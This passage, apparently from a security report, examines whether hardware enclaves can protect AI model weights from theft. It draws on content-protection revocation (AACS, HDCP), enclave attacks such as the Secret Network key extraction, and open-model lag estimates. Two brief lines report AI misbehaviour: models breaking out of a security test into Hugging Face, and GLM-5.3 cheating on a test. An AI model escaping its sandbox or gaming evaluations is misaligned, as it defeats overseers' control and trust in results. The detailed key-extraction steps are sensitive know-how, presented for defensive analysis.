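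| Excluded by the vendor | TEE.fail | Rely on physical security, or keep the weights away from hosts who might attack |

Fixing TEE.fail also requires new hardware, because microcode can't replace the encryption circuits. The attack has its own row in the table because neither Intel nor AMD has promised that hardware. If the next generation of processors will fix a flaw, a developer can plan around it, for example by waiting for those processors. But if the maker excludes an attack from its threat model, the next generation may have the same weakness and still meet the maker's specification.

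Vendors also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who inferred sensitive data from TDX machines by observing patterns of memory access. Unmitigated Risk reports that the researchers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word. Intel says programmers can prevent this with suitable code inside the enclave, which leaves the developer to make the repair in the program that runs the model.

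It is hardest to tell whether a flaw was patched before or after someone used it. We know the 2022 flaws were used because the researchers who broke into the Secret Network announced it. A thief would have kept quiet, and the developer would see the same patched machines and valid attestations whether or not anyone had used the flaw.

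## What happened when content-protection keys leaked?

Film studios faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. They sell encrypted films that customers' players must decrypt, and some customers want to copy the films. Attackers have often published the keys they extracted from players, so outsiders can see what a repair achieves more easily than with enclaves.

### How AACS shuts out a player

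Blu-ray discs use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). The companies behind it, including Intel, Sony and Disney, expected some keys to leak. The licensing body's specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (AACS LA, 2012), lists revoking individual devices' keys among the design goals.

Every player contains a set of secret device keys. Every disc contains a media key block, which holds one or more encrypted copies of a media key. To play a disc, the player:

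1. uses its device keys to compute a processing key, which decrypts one copy of the media key;
2. combines the media key with an identifier for the film, and uses the result to decrypt the title key;
3. decrypts the film with the title key.

If someone extracts a player's keys, AACS LA issues a new media key block for future discs. The revoked player can't decrypt any of the block's copies of the media key, so it can't play those discs. All other players have to keep working, including those that never go online. AACS LA could encrypt the media key separately for each remaining player, but there may be millions of them.

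Suppose there are eight players, and someone has published the keys of player 3. In a simple design, the players form groups of one, two, four and eight, and each group shares a key. Player 3 has the keys for {3}, {3,4}, {1 to 4} and {1 to 8}. Before the leak, a disc needs one copy of the media key, encrypted for {1 to 8}. After the leak, AACS LA can't use any of player 3's four keys. The largest groups without player 3 are {4}, {1,2} and {5 to 8}, so a new disc needs three copies. Each doubling of the number of players adds one more copy, so a new disc would need 22 copies with about 4.2 million players (2 to the power of 22).

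AACS uses a different method, called subset difference, which needs only one copy in this case. Its keys belong to everyone outside a group. For example, every player except 3 can compute the key not{3}, and every player except 3 and 4 can compute not{3,4}. A one-way function leads from the keys of larger groups to those of smaller ones. Whoever has not{1 to 4} can compute not{3,4}, and from that not{3}, but nobody can work backwards. The players therefore get not{3} as follows:

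| Player | Relevant stored keys | Steps to not{3} |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | not{1 to 4} | Compute not{3,4}, then not{3} |
| 1 and 2 | not{3,4} | Compute not{3} |
| 4 | not{3} | None |
| 3 | not{4}, not{1,2}, not{5 to 8} | Impossible, because none of these leads to not{3} |

AACS LA encrypts the media key once, with a processing key derived from not{3}, and seven players can read it.

If player 6 leaks too, no single key excludes both 3 and 6 without also excluding honest players. Each half of the tree therefore has its own set of keys, and so does each pair. The new disc carries one copy for "players 1 to 4 except 3" and another for "players 5 to 8 except 6". This means each player has to store more keys: three for the whole tree, two for its half and one for its pair, or six in total. In a tree of 4.2 million players, each player stores 253 keys (22 + 21 + ... + 1), the same number that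 van Schaik and colleagues found in a real software player.

According to AACS LA, a disc needs an average of 1.28 encrypted copies per revoked player. Each copy takes 16 bytes, so revoking a thousand scattered players adds about 20 kilobytes of key data to a disc.

### PowerDVD

That software player was CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC. These discs use a newer version of the scheme, AACS2, whose specification AACS LA has not published. PowerDVD kept the AACS2 keys in an SGX enclave.

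PowerDVD shipped without the device keys, which CyberLink's server sent only after the enclave attested to it. CyberLink also encrypted the enclave code that implements AACS2 and used commercial software to disguise much of the rest. But PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel's service rated out of date.

Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack known since 2018, to extract the attestation key from a computer with a sixth-generation Intel Core i7 and old microcode. They ran CyberLink's key-downloading code as an ordinary program, outside any enclave, and used the stolen key to sign a false statement that the code was running inside one. CyberLink's server accepted the statement and sent production device keys. The researchers then adapted VLC, a free media player, and played an unmodified Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

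Intel's recovery had worked in this case, since its service reported that the machine was vulnerable, but CyberLink chose to accept it anyway. According to SGX.Fail, the SGX requirement already excluded many PCs, and CyberLink could not reasonably expect film viewers to install BIOS updates as well. The researchers thought it likely that PowerDVD would continue to trust unpatched machines. They considered AACS2 itself technically well designed and blamed its defeat on its reliance on SGX.

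They recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups, each with its own keys, so that AACS LA could revoke one group without affecting the others. AACS LA does revoke players. Van Schaik and colleagues found from published discs that it had revoked nine ranges of keys, covering 45 players, between versions 61 and 70 of the media key block, and a single range of 1,000 between versions 70 and 72.

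The discs don't show why AACS LA revoked these players, or how many of the 1,000 had leaked keys. A continuous range is easy to revoke because one key can exclude a whole branch of the tree, so AACS LA may have cut off many players to be sure of stopping a few. The 1,000 players are about 0.02 per cent of the tree's 4.2 million.

### How a studio can find the leaking player

AACS LA can revoke a player only if it knows which player's keys leaked. If the attacker publishes the device keys, AACS LA can use them to identify the player. A more careful attacker keeps the keys secret and releases only decrypted films.

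Traitor tracing identifies whose keys were used to produce a pirated release. In one form, a disc carries several slightly different versions of certain scenes, and each player can decrypt only one version of each scene. Each pirated film narrows down the suspects further. AACS calls the keys for these versions sequence keys. AACS 2.1 refines the method by giving different players different media keys from the same disc.

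Tracing works only if studios use it. *AACS*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reported in 2007 that none of the discs its authors had seen used sequence keys. The post called this a mystery, but some readers suggested that tracing was unnecessary at the time because the leaks clearly came from one or two software players.

### The 2007 processing key

The Princeton post was a response to someone called Arnezami, who had published a processing key that apparently worked on every AACS disc then on sale. Each player can compute billions of processing keys from its device keys, so the studios could have used different ones on different discs. But according to Princeton CITP, all existing discs listed the same 512 keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them. The number is probably 512 because AACS has room for 2^31 players, which makes 512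 trees of 4.2 million each.

All the discs used the same list, so Arnezami needed only one key to open them. That key also revealed little about its source. It was one of 512, so it narrowed the search only to about 0.2 per cent of all possible players. If the studios had varied the list, Arnezami would have had to publish many keys, and each would have narrowed the search further.

AACS LA then revoked the key, so it did not work on later discs. It still worked on discs that people already owned, because a disc's media key block cannot be changed after pressing.

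### The HDCP master key

In September 2010, someone anonymously posted online the master key of another scheme, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP). HDCP encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. This leak was much worse than the one in 2007 because anyone with the master key could compute valid keys for any device.

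The master key is a square table of secret numbers. Each device has a public identity, which selects some of the rows or columns, and a private key, which is the sum of those rows or columns. A table of four rows and four columns is enough to show how this works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
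| Row 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the player's identity selects rows 1 and 2. The licensing authority adds these rows and gives the player the private key (5, 5, 8, 10). The television's identity selects columns 2 and 4, which add up to its private key, (12, 3, 3, 13).

The two devices exchange identities. The television's identity selects columns 2 and 4, so the player adds the second and fourth numbers of its own key and gets 5 + 10 = 15. The television adds the first and second numbers of its key and gets 12 + 3 = 15. Both now have the same secret number, which they never sent over the cable, and they use it to encrypt the video. The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns of much larger numbers, and each identity selects 20 of the 40.

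The weakness is that a private key is only a sum of rows, so an attacker who collects enough keys can work out the individual rows by solving simultaneous equations. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues pointed this out in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. Their attack needed the keys of 40 devices with a suitable mix of identities, after which an ordinary computer could recover the master key in seconds. A random set of 40 devices was suitable about 30 per cent of the time, and a random set of 50 almost always contained a suitable 40. An attacker did not have to break into any devices, because manufacturers could buy 10,000 keys from the authority for $16,000. The designers had given up standard cryptography because they wanted a scheme that fitted into fewer than 10,000 logic gates.

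Fourteen years after the leak, speakers at a hacker congress claimed responsibility. In the abstract of their talk, *The master key* (38C3, 2024), they say they derived the key using public sources and fairly cheap hardware.

HDCP had a revocation list, but it could not stop an attacker with the leaked master key, who could choose a new identity and compute its private key. There are about 138 billion possible identities, one for each way to select 20 rows out of 40, and blocking them all would also block every honest device. Crosby and colleagues described a simpler attack, in which a forged television replies with the identity the player has just sent, so the authority could not block that identity without blocking the player.

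The licensing authority needed a new protocol to make revocation work again. *Reposted* (2012), a blog post on HDCP's cryptography, explains that version 2 uses standard encryption, certificates and a revocation list. When the post appeared, most televisions probably still used version 1.

The difference between the two leaks also matters for enclaves. AACS puts a one-way function between the keys at the top of its tree and those below, so the processing key that Arnezami published did not reveal the others. Intel and AMD chips also derive their keys with one-way functions. An attacker who extracts signing keys from 40 servers can impersonate those 40 servers, but the chip maker can still revoke those keys. A leaked root secret is more like HDCP's master key, because it also yields the replacement keys.

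### Are model weights more like the key or the film?

AACS is a fair example of a repair that works. AACS LA can exclude one player out of millions with a few bytes of data, without recalling any discs or affecting anyone else. But revocation does not make a leaked key secret again or change the discs already sold. A film that someone has decrypted stays decrypted, and anyone can watch it on a device that has never had an AACS key.

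For a model developer, the parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows:

| Film | Model | What revocation can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A player's device keys | A machine's attestation key | Stop the key from opening anything new |
| The title key | The data key | Nothing for existing encrypted copies |
| The decrypted film | The decrypted weights | Nothing |

When a chip maker describes a broken enclave as repairable, it is referring to the first row. The weights belong in the last one.

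In the first row, the developer is better off than the studio, because a thief with a stolen attestation key still has to get the data key from the developer's key server. Revoking the attestation key before the thief requests the data key can therefore protect the current model as well as the next one. AACS revocation can't protect films on discs already sold, because a Blu-ray disc contains everything a player needs apart from the device keys, and a thief with a revoked key can still open old discs without contacting anyone.

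The developers of the Secret Network, a blockchain, replaced its master key after van Schaik and colleagues extracted it. The new key protects later transactions, but anyone who had copied the old key could still read the transactions made under it. An attacker did not have to extract the old key before the developers reacted. SGX.Fail explains that anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine in time already had an encrypted copy of the key on disk, and could extract it months or years later. A model developer has the same problem if a vulnerable machine has already stored the data key or the weights in a form that its enclave can open.

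### How far does the comparison hold?

The 2007 Blu-ray leak is encouraging for AI developers in one respect. Studios kept releasing films on Blu-ray afterward because they earn money from new titles as well as old ones, and revocation protects the new ones. A developer likewise expects to replace its current model with a better one. If the chip maker repairs the enclave before the new model arrives, the developer can run it on the same hardware, and the thief has only the old model.

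The losses are very different, though. A pirated film costs the studio sales, but viewers can do little with it except watch it. A thief can run a stolen model, alter it and use it to cause harm, for instance to plan cyberattacks. The victims may have no connection with the developer, so higher sales of the next model don't make up for the damage.

Content protection can also remain useful after it is broken. When the HDCP master key leaked, Intel confirmed that the key was real but maintained that HDCP would remain effective. TechSpot reported that Intel cited the several hundred licensed manufacturers that would continue to use HDCP and American law against devices that circumvent copy protection. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned" but expected little to change for consumers. It argued that HDCP had always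 been mainly a way to shape the electronics market. A broken scheme can still serve this purpose if most manufacturers keep following its rules and copying remains inconvenient for most customers.

A model developer has to worry about the most capable attackers rather than the average customer. A foreign intelligence service needs to steal the weights only once, and it is unlikely to fear a lawsuit over copy protection.

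Such a thief would also be harder to trace. Film pirates usually want an audience, so the studio can get a copy and look for the marks. A developer could mark individual copies of its weights in a similar way, but it could read the mark only if it saw the stolen copy, or at least its output. A thief who runs the model privately exposes neither, so the developer might keep sending new models to the host that leaked the last one.

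## Why can no patch bring back leaked weights?

A patch changes a machine, but a thief who has copied the weights no longer needs that machine. The argument that such a loss is permanent has four premises:

1. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.
2. A decrypted copy works without the enclave.
3. Copies are cheap to make and easy to hide.
4. The owner can't change what a copied file does.

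If all four hold, the chip maker could repair every enclave in the world and the thief's copy would run exactly as before.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise holds for now because homomorphic encryption, which would make it false, is too slow for large models. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs, even on NVIDIA's confidential computing hardware. That hardware controls who can read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because the GPU reads the weights for every request and decryption would slow each read. An attacker who gets around the access control, for example with a hardware probe, could therefore copy the unencrypted weights.

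The second premise holds because the model's arithmetic doesn't depend on the enclave. Some thieves won't have enough computing power to run the model, but the file doesn't expire, so they can rent machines, sell the weights to someone better equipped or wait for hardware to get cheaper. They can also steal the computing power. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and hardware. One group cost its victims more than $100,000 this way.

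Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, but a competitor with the stolen weights could reuse or adapt them at what Jain and colleagues call negligible marginal cost. Copies are also easy to hide, since a model of several hundred gigabytes fits on one hard disk. Even a cooperative thief who handed over a disk could not prove that no other copy exists.

As for the fourth premise, some products do let their owners control them remotely. The owner of a stolen phone can often wipe it, because the phone still runs the maker's software and connects to the maker's servers. But weights are only numbers, and the thief chooses the program that reads them. Before a theft, a developer could train a model to perform badly unless the user enters a password, but the thief could try to remove this defect with further training.

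### Partial and degraded copies

A partial copy of the weights helps a thief less than a full one. A model passes its input through one layer after another, so a copy missing a third of the layers is unlikely to produce anything useful. A patch that arrives during the copying can therefore still keep the thief from getting a working model.

A patch would have to arrive quickly to stop an attacker from copying all the weights. At 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, a 744-gigabyte model takes about a week to copy. Van Schaik and colleagues measured a median delay of 52 days for BIOS updates. If the fix took that long, an attacker could copy the whole model before it arrived at only 1.3 megabits per second.

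An attacker may also be able to combine partial copies. Jain and colleagues point out that a model in service uses the same weights for millions of requests, so someone who captures different parts on different days can fit them together. Their software is designed to make this harder by scattering the weights around the GPU's memory and changing the order of the layers. It offers no protection if the attacker controls the operating system that runs the model.

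Degraded copies are more dangerous than incomplete ones. Engineers routinely quantise models, storing each weight with fewer bits, to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Using four bits per weight instead of eight shrinks the 744-gigabyte model to 372 gigabytes, often with only a small loss of quality. A thief can do the same to save time or disk space and still have a working model.

### Which secrets can an owner replace?

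Other secrets have this problem too. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took billing records, datasets and credentials for other systems. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* that model weights were also affected. The Russian business magazine Инк adds that Uber, a Fireworks customer, was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen personal data such as names, addresses and dates of birth.

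Fireworks could revoke the credentials. Uber could offer its drivers credit monitoring, but nobody can issue them new dates of birth. The table below puts secrets in order, from those that an owner can replace most completely to those where replacement does least:

| Secret | What replacement achieves | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Verifiers can reject new forgeries | Anything obtained with earlier forgeries |
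| Password | The old password no longer opens the account | Everything read or copied before the change |
| Decryption key | Data encrypted later is safe from the old key | All data encrypted under the old key, if the thief has the files |
| Stored message or personal record | Usually nothing, because the information stays the same | The information |
| Model | The developer has a new model to sell or use | A working copy of the old model |

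The losses in the last two rows are equally irreversible. A stolen medical record reveals a fixed set of facts about one person, whereas a stolen model can keep doing new work, including work nobody had thought of when it was stolen. But a patient can't get a new medical history, while a developer can at least train a better model.

### The Secret Network

The Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key researchers extracted in 2022, is a case where an enclave's owner repaired everything it could. Unlike most blockchains, which let anyone read every transaction, the Secret Network encrypts transactions and processes them in enclaves so that users can keep their balances and payments private.

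The network derived its decryption keys from a single 32-byte random number, the consensus seed. Every participating machine, or node, kept this seed in its enclave, because all nodes had to read the same encrypted records. The seed had not changed since the network began. To avoid attesting again after each restart, each node encrypted the seed with a sealing key that only its own enclave could derive, and stored the result on disk.

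Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with an Intel Xeon E-2334 processor, which had a publicly known flaw that leaked enclave data. Taking part in decisions about new blocks required a deposit of about $35,000, but a node that only read the records had to do no more than pass attestation. Intel's service still trusted the server, so the network sent it the seed. The researchers then:

1. started the enclave program that decrypts the stored seed;
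2. paused it just after it had expanded the 16-byte sealing key into the series of "round keys" that the encryption method uses;
3. read fragments of this series through the flaw;
4. filled in the gaps, which is possible because each round key can be calculated from its neighbours;
5. worked back to the sealing key, trying each of ten possible positions in the series until one result opened the file.

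The researchers now had the seed in readable form. One of them, Andrew Miller, called it "the master decryption key for the whole network" in a statement quoted by The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022). They could have used it to reconstruct all users' balances and payment histories, but they decrypted only their own transactions.

The developers stopped new nodes from joining, removed the vulnerable ones and deleted the secrets on them. Secret Network (2022) said it was confident that no data had leaked. It estimated that the flaw affected fewer than 5 per cent of nodes, and that only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public. Some of these belonged to the researchers, and it could link nearly all the others to known participants.

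SGX.Fail was less confident because the estimate covered only registered machines. The operator of a secure node could have encrypted a copy of the seed for a vulnerable machine without registering that machine. Secret Network considered this theoretically possible but implausible. Its registration records can't show whether this happened, because the final extraction takes place offline.

The network later moved to a new seed. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that the upgrade left existing data under the old seed, and that every new node receives both seeds to read old and new data. Software to re-encrypt the old data was then still in development. Re-encryption would not have protected the copies of the old encrypted records that the blockchain had already distributed. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users should assume the privacy of all those transactions was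 compromised.

In 2025, some of the same researchers announced WireTap, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with equipment costing about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). They used it to get a fake enclave into Secret Network's test system. Secret Network had by then changed the seed again, closed the network to new nodes and drawn up a list of trusted nodes. It had no evidence of theft and described the new seed as a precaution.

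Later that year, Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract the master key again, this time from a newer type of server. Secret Network replied that no data was at risk. Its list of trusted nodes would keep out strangers' machines but offers less protection against a trusted operator who attacks their own machine.

### Delayed theft

An attacker can store an encrypted secret before they are able to decrypt it. On the Secret Network, according to SGX.Fail, getting the encrypted seed onto a vulnerable machine required no expertise. The attacker had to do this before the developers closed registration on 4 October 2022, but could leave the difficult extraction for later.

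The same could happen to a model. Suppose a host runs a developer's model for six months in 2026, and the enclave stores the data key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key. The host copies the disk. In 2029, the host retires the server, and someone finds a new flaw in its processor. An attacker restores the copy of the disk, uses the flaw to extract the sealing key, decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

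A flaw discovered in 2029 can expose what the enclave stored in 2026, even if every patch was installed in the meantime, because patched firmware can still derive the sealing keys of earlier versions. *SGAxe* starts from an attack that reads an enclave's memory and extends it to the enclave's long-term storage.

Developers have several defences, which work only if they are in place early enough:

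| Measure | When it helps | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Use fresh session keys to send the data key, and erase them afterwards | The attacker has recorded the traffic and breaks into the machine later | The attacker takes the data key itself from the enclave's memory or disk |
| Keep the data key only in memory, never on disk | The attacker obtains a retired machine | The attacker breaks the enclave while the model is running |
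| Delete every copy of the data key | The attacker has only the encrypted weights | The host has kept a sealed copy of the key |
| Re-encrypt the weights with a new key | The attacker has the old key but not the old file | The attacker has both |

Deletion is the hardest of these to verify, because an enclave can erase its own memory but not a backup that the host made of the disk. A developer can avoid the problem by never letting the enclave store the key, but the enclave must then request it again from the key server after every restart.

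A developer who re-encrypts the weights also needs to delete the old key from every working machine. Otherwise, someone who saved the old file can later get the key from any machine that still has it. The Secret Network took on this risk when it gave new nodes both the old and new seeds.

### Can anyone recall a stolen model?

If technical measures come too late, an owner can try to get the copies removed, as Meta did in 2023. That February, it gave access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and met its conditions. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass parts of it on to others.

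Meta sent takedown requests to websites that host software and AI models, including GitHub and Hugging Face. Removing a file or link from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and a torrent has no central server to shut down. By mid-March, free software could run a quantised version of the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

The LLaMA leak is an imperfect test of whether leaked weights can be recalled. Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders, and in July 2023 it released the next version for almost anyone to download. A company with a more valuable secret might have pursued the copies more aggressively, but it still wouldn't have known who had them.

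Lawsuits work best against a thief who can be identified and found, and who has something to lose. A court can order a company to stop selling access to a stolen model, and the threat of such an order probably deters most legitimate businesses from using one. An owner's rights against strangers who download leaked weights are less clear. Copyright may not cover numbers produced by training, and trade secret protection can lapse once a secret is widely known.

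Detection can help identify the source of a leak. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it resembled the models of Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and described it as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Such a watermark can give the owner evidence for a lawsuit and a reason to stop supplying a customer, but it doesn't disable the leaked copy.

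Governments could also restrict thieves' access to computing power, for example through export controls on chips or identity checks by cloud companies. This could limit how many copies a thief runs at once, and therefore how much damage they do. Preventing anyone from running a single copy is much harder, because eight GPUs are enough to run a model of 744 billion parameters, and many organisations have eight GPUs.

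The alternative is to deter the theft. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. The specialists gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The threat of punishment can persuade a government not to attack, but it has failed once the weights are stolen.

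### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of the weights of a leading developer's current closed model. The leaked Miqu model was closed, but Mistral called it old. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face in July 2026, exposing internal datasets and user credentials. The article does not mention closed weights.

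The best-known accusations of model theft concern distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that American security agencies made similar allegations about six Chinese companies in September 2026. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without touching its weights, so an enclave would not prevent it.

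The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief has reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice. Victims who notice can still misjudge the loss at first. TechRadar reports that Fireworks initially found no evidence of access to customers' models, but later acknowledged "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts.

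The reports don't identify which models' weights were affected at Fireworks. The company mainly offers open models, so these may have been versions that customers had adapted for their own use. Инк reports that Fireworks has since closed the known critical vulnerabilities. That protects weights the intruders had not taken and models that customers upload in future, but it doesn't affect any copy the intruders already have.

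## How fast does a stolen model lose its value and its danger?

A thief can keep a stolen model for ever, but newer models soon surpass it. The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 still work, yet few people would choose them now that better models are free to download. Treating a leak as a permanent loss therefore seems exaggerated. The developer loses its lead over free models, but it would probably have lost most of that lead within a year anyway. If so, an enclave only has to protect the weights until other models catch up. How far this is true depends on what the thief wants the model for.

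### How far open models trail closed ones

Once an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) is as good as the stolen one, the thief can get the same abilities for free. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It based this estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

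For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is that day's lag, and the average lag is four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This test is lenient, and the average lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher.

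For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open model with a score of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

Epoch gives two reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than its estimate of four months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, so those models have no scores. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's estimate, the gap is nearly eight months.

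In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag for cyberattacks alone in two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In one test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

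The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they have no active defenders. Together, the tests give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from most of 2025.

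### Why an average lag does not date a capability

The time open models take to match a closed model differs by ability, even for the same open model. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability, but one from four months earlier in cyberattacks. Adding four months to a model's release date therefore won't reliably predict when an open equivalent will appear.

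Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026, and estimates of its lag vary more. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, succeeded in 56, which suggests a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index for cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

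A particular ability can also arrive suddenly. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, did so in none. A month later, GLM-5.3 gained full control about as often as Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the two sets of results come from different testers, but nobody could have predicted the date of this jump from an average.

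The lag also measures only how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now. yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on another combined index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model scored 60. Someone who steals the best closed model gets a model that scores 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open model will reach that score.

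Finally, open models appear only when their developers decide to publish them. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work. If the leading open developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a day every day. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether future open models will match the large advances in cyber ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

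### Commercial value

The objection is most convincing for sales, because a thief who sells access to a stolen model has to compete with open models that customers can run legally and often more cheaply. A long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

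Suppose a model's advantage over the free alternatives is worth $100 million a month on the day of the theft, and that this advantage halves every six months. After *t* months, the remaining share is (1/2)^(*t*/6):

| Months after the theft | Remaining share | Value per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 million |
| 6 | 50% | $50 million |
| 12 | 25% | $25 million |
| 24 | 6.25% | $6.25 million |
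| 36 | 1.6% | $1.6 million |

The model's commercial value, summed over all months, is about $870 million. Half of that falls in the first six months and another quarter in the next six. An enclave that holds for only a year after release therefore protects three quarters of the value. An attacker who copies the encrypted weights in 2026 and can't decrypt them until 2029 gets less than 2 per cent of the original monthly advantage.

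The six months are an assumption, because Epoch and AISI measured when open models catch up with closed ones, not how quickly customers stop paying for closed ones. Some customers switch to an open model before it catches up because it is cheap and good enough, while others stay with a closed model for years because they trust the supplier.

### Strategic value

A rival developer can gain more from stolen weights than a reseller can, because it can use the model in its own research and as a source of training data. Rivals who rely on distillation have to get a closed model's answers through the developer's service, and the developer can limit their use or close their accounts. (According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did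 not respond to a request for comment.) A rival with the weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow. It also sees the probability that the model assigns to every possible next word, which is more useful for training than the answer alone.

A rival that has trained its own model on this data keeps the benefit after the stolen copy is out of date. It can also train the stolen model further. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the initial, most expensive stage. In Anthropic's test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took control in 4 per cent of tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none. A capable thief could improve a stolen model in the same way, without paying for the initial training.

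The rival learns less about methods from the weights. They reveal the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, but not the training data, the training software or the failed experiments that led to the final design. An enclave that only runs a finished model doesn't need to contain any of these, so a thief who breaks it gets the weights without them, whereas one who breaks into the developer's own network may get them too.

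Stealing a frontier model can save a company years of work yet put it only a few months ahead of the models it could already use. Advocates of stronger security sometimes warn that a single theft could erase years of advantage, and they may be counting the work saved. If a company that would need two years to build a frontier model by itself steals one instead, it saves two years of work. But it could already have downloaded an open model about four months behind the frontier, so the theft gives it a model only four months more advanced. To build the next model, it still needs the chips, staff and methods that it lacked before.

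A loss of years is more plausible in other cases. The published lags don't cover unreleased models, and the stolen model might be one. Open developers might stop publishing, or might fall behind if closed developers succeed in blocking distillation. A lead of a few months could also grow if the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research. There is little public evidence on how large this effect would be, so a warning about years of lost advantage is hard to confirm or dismiss.

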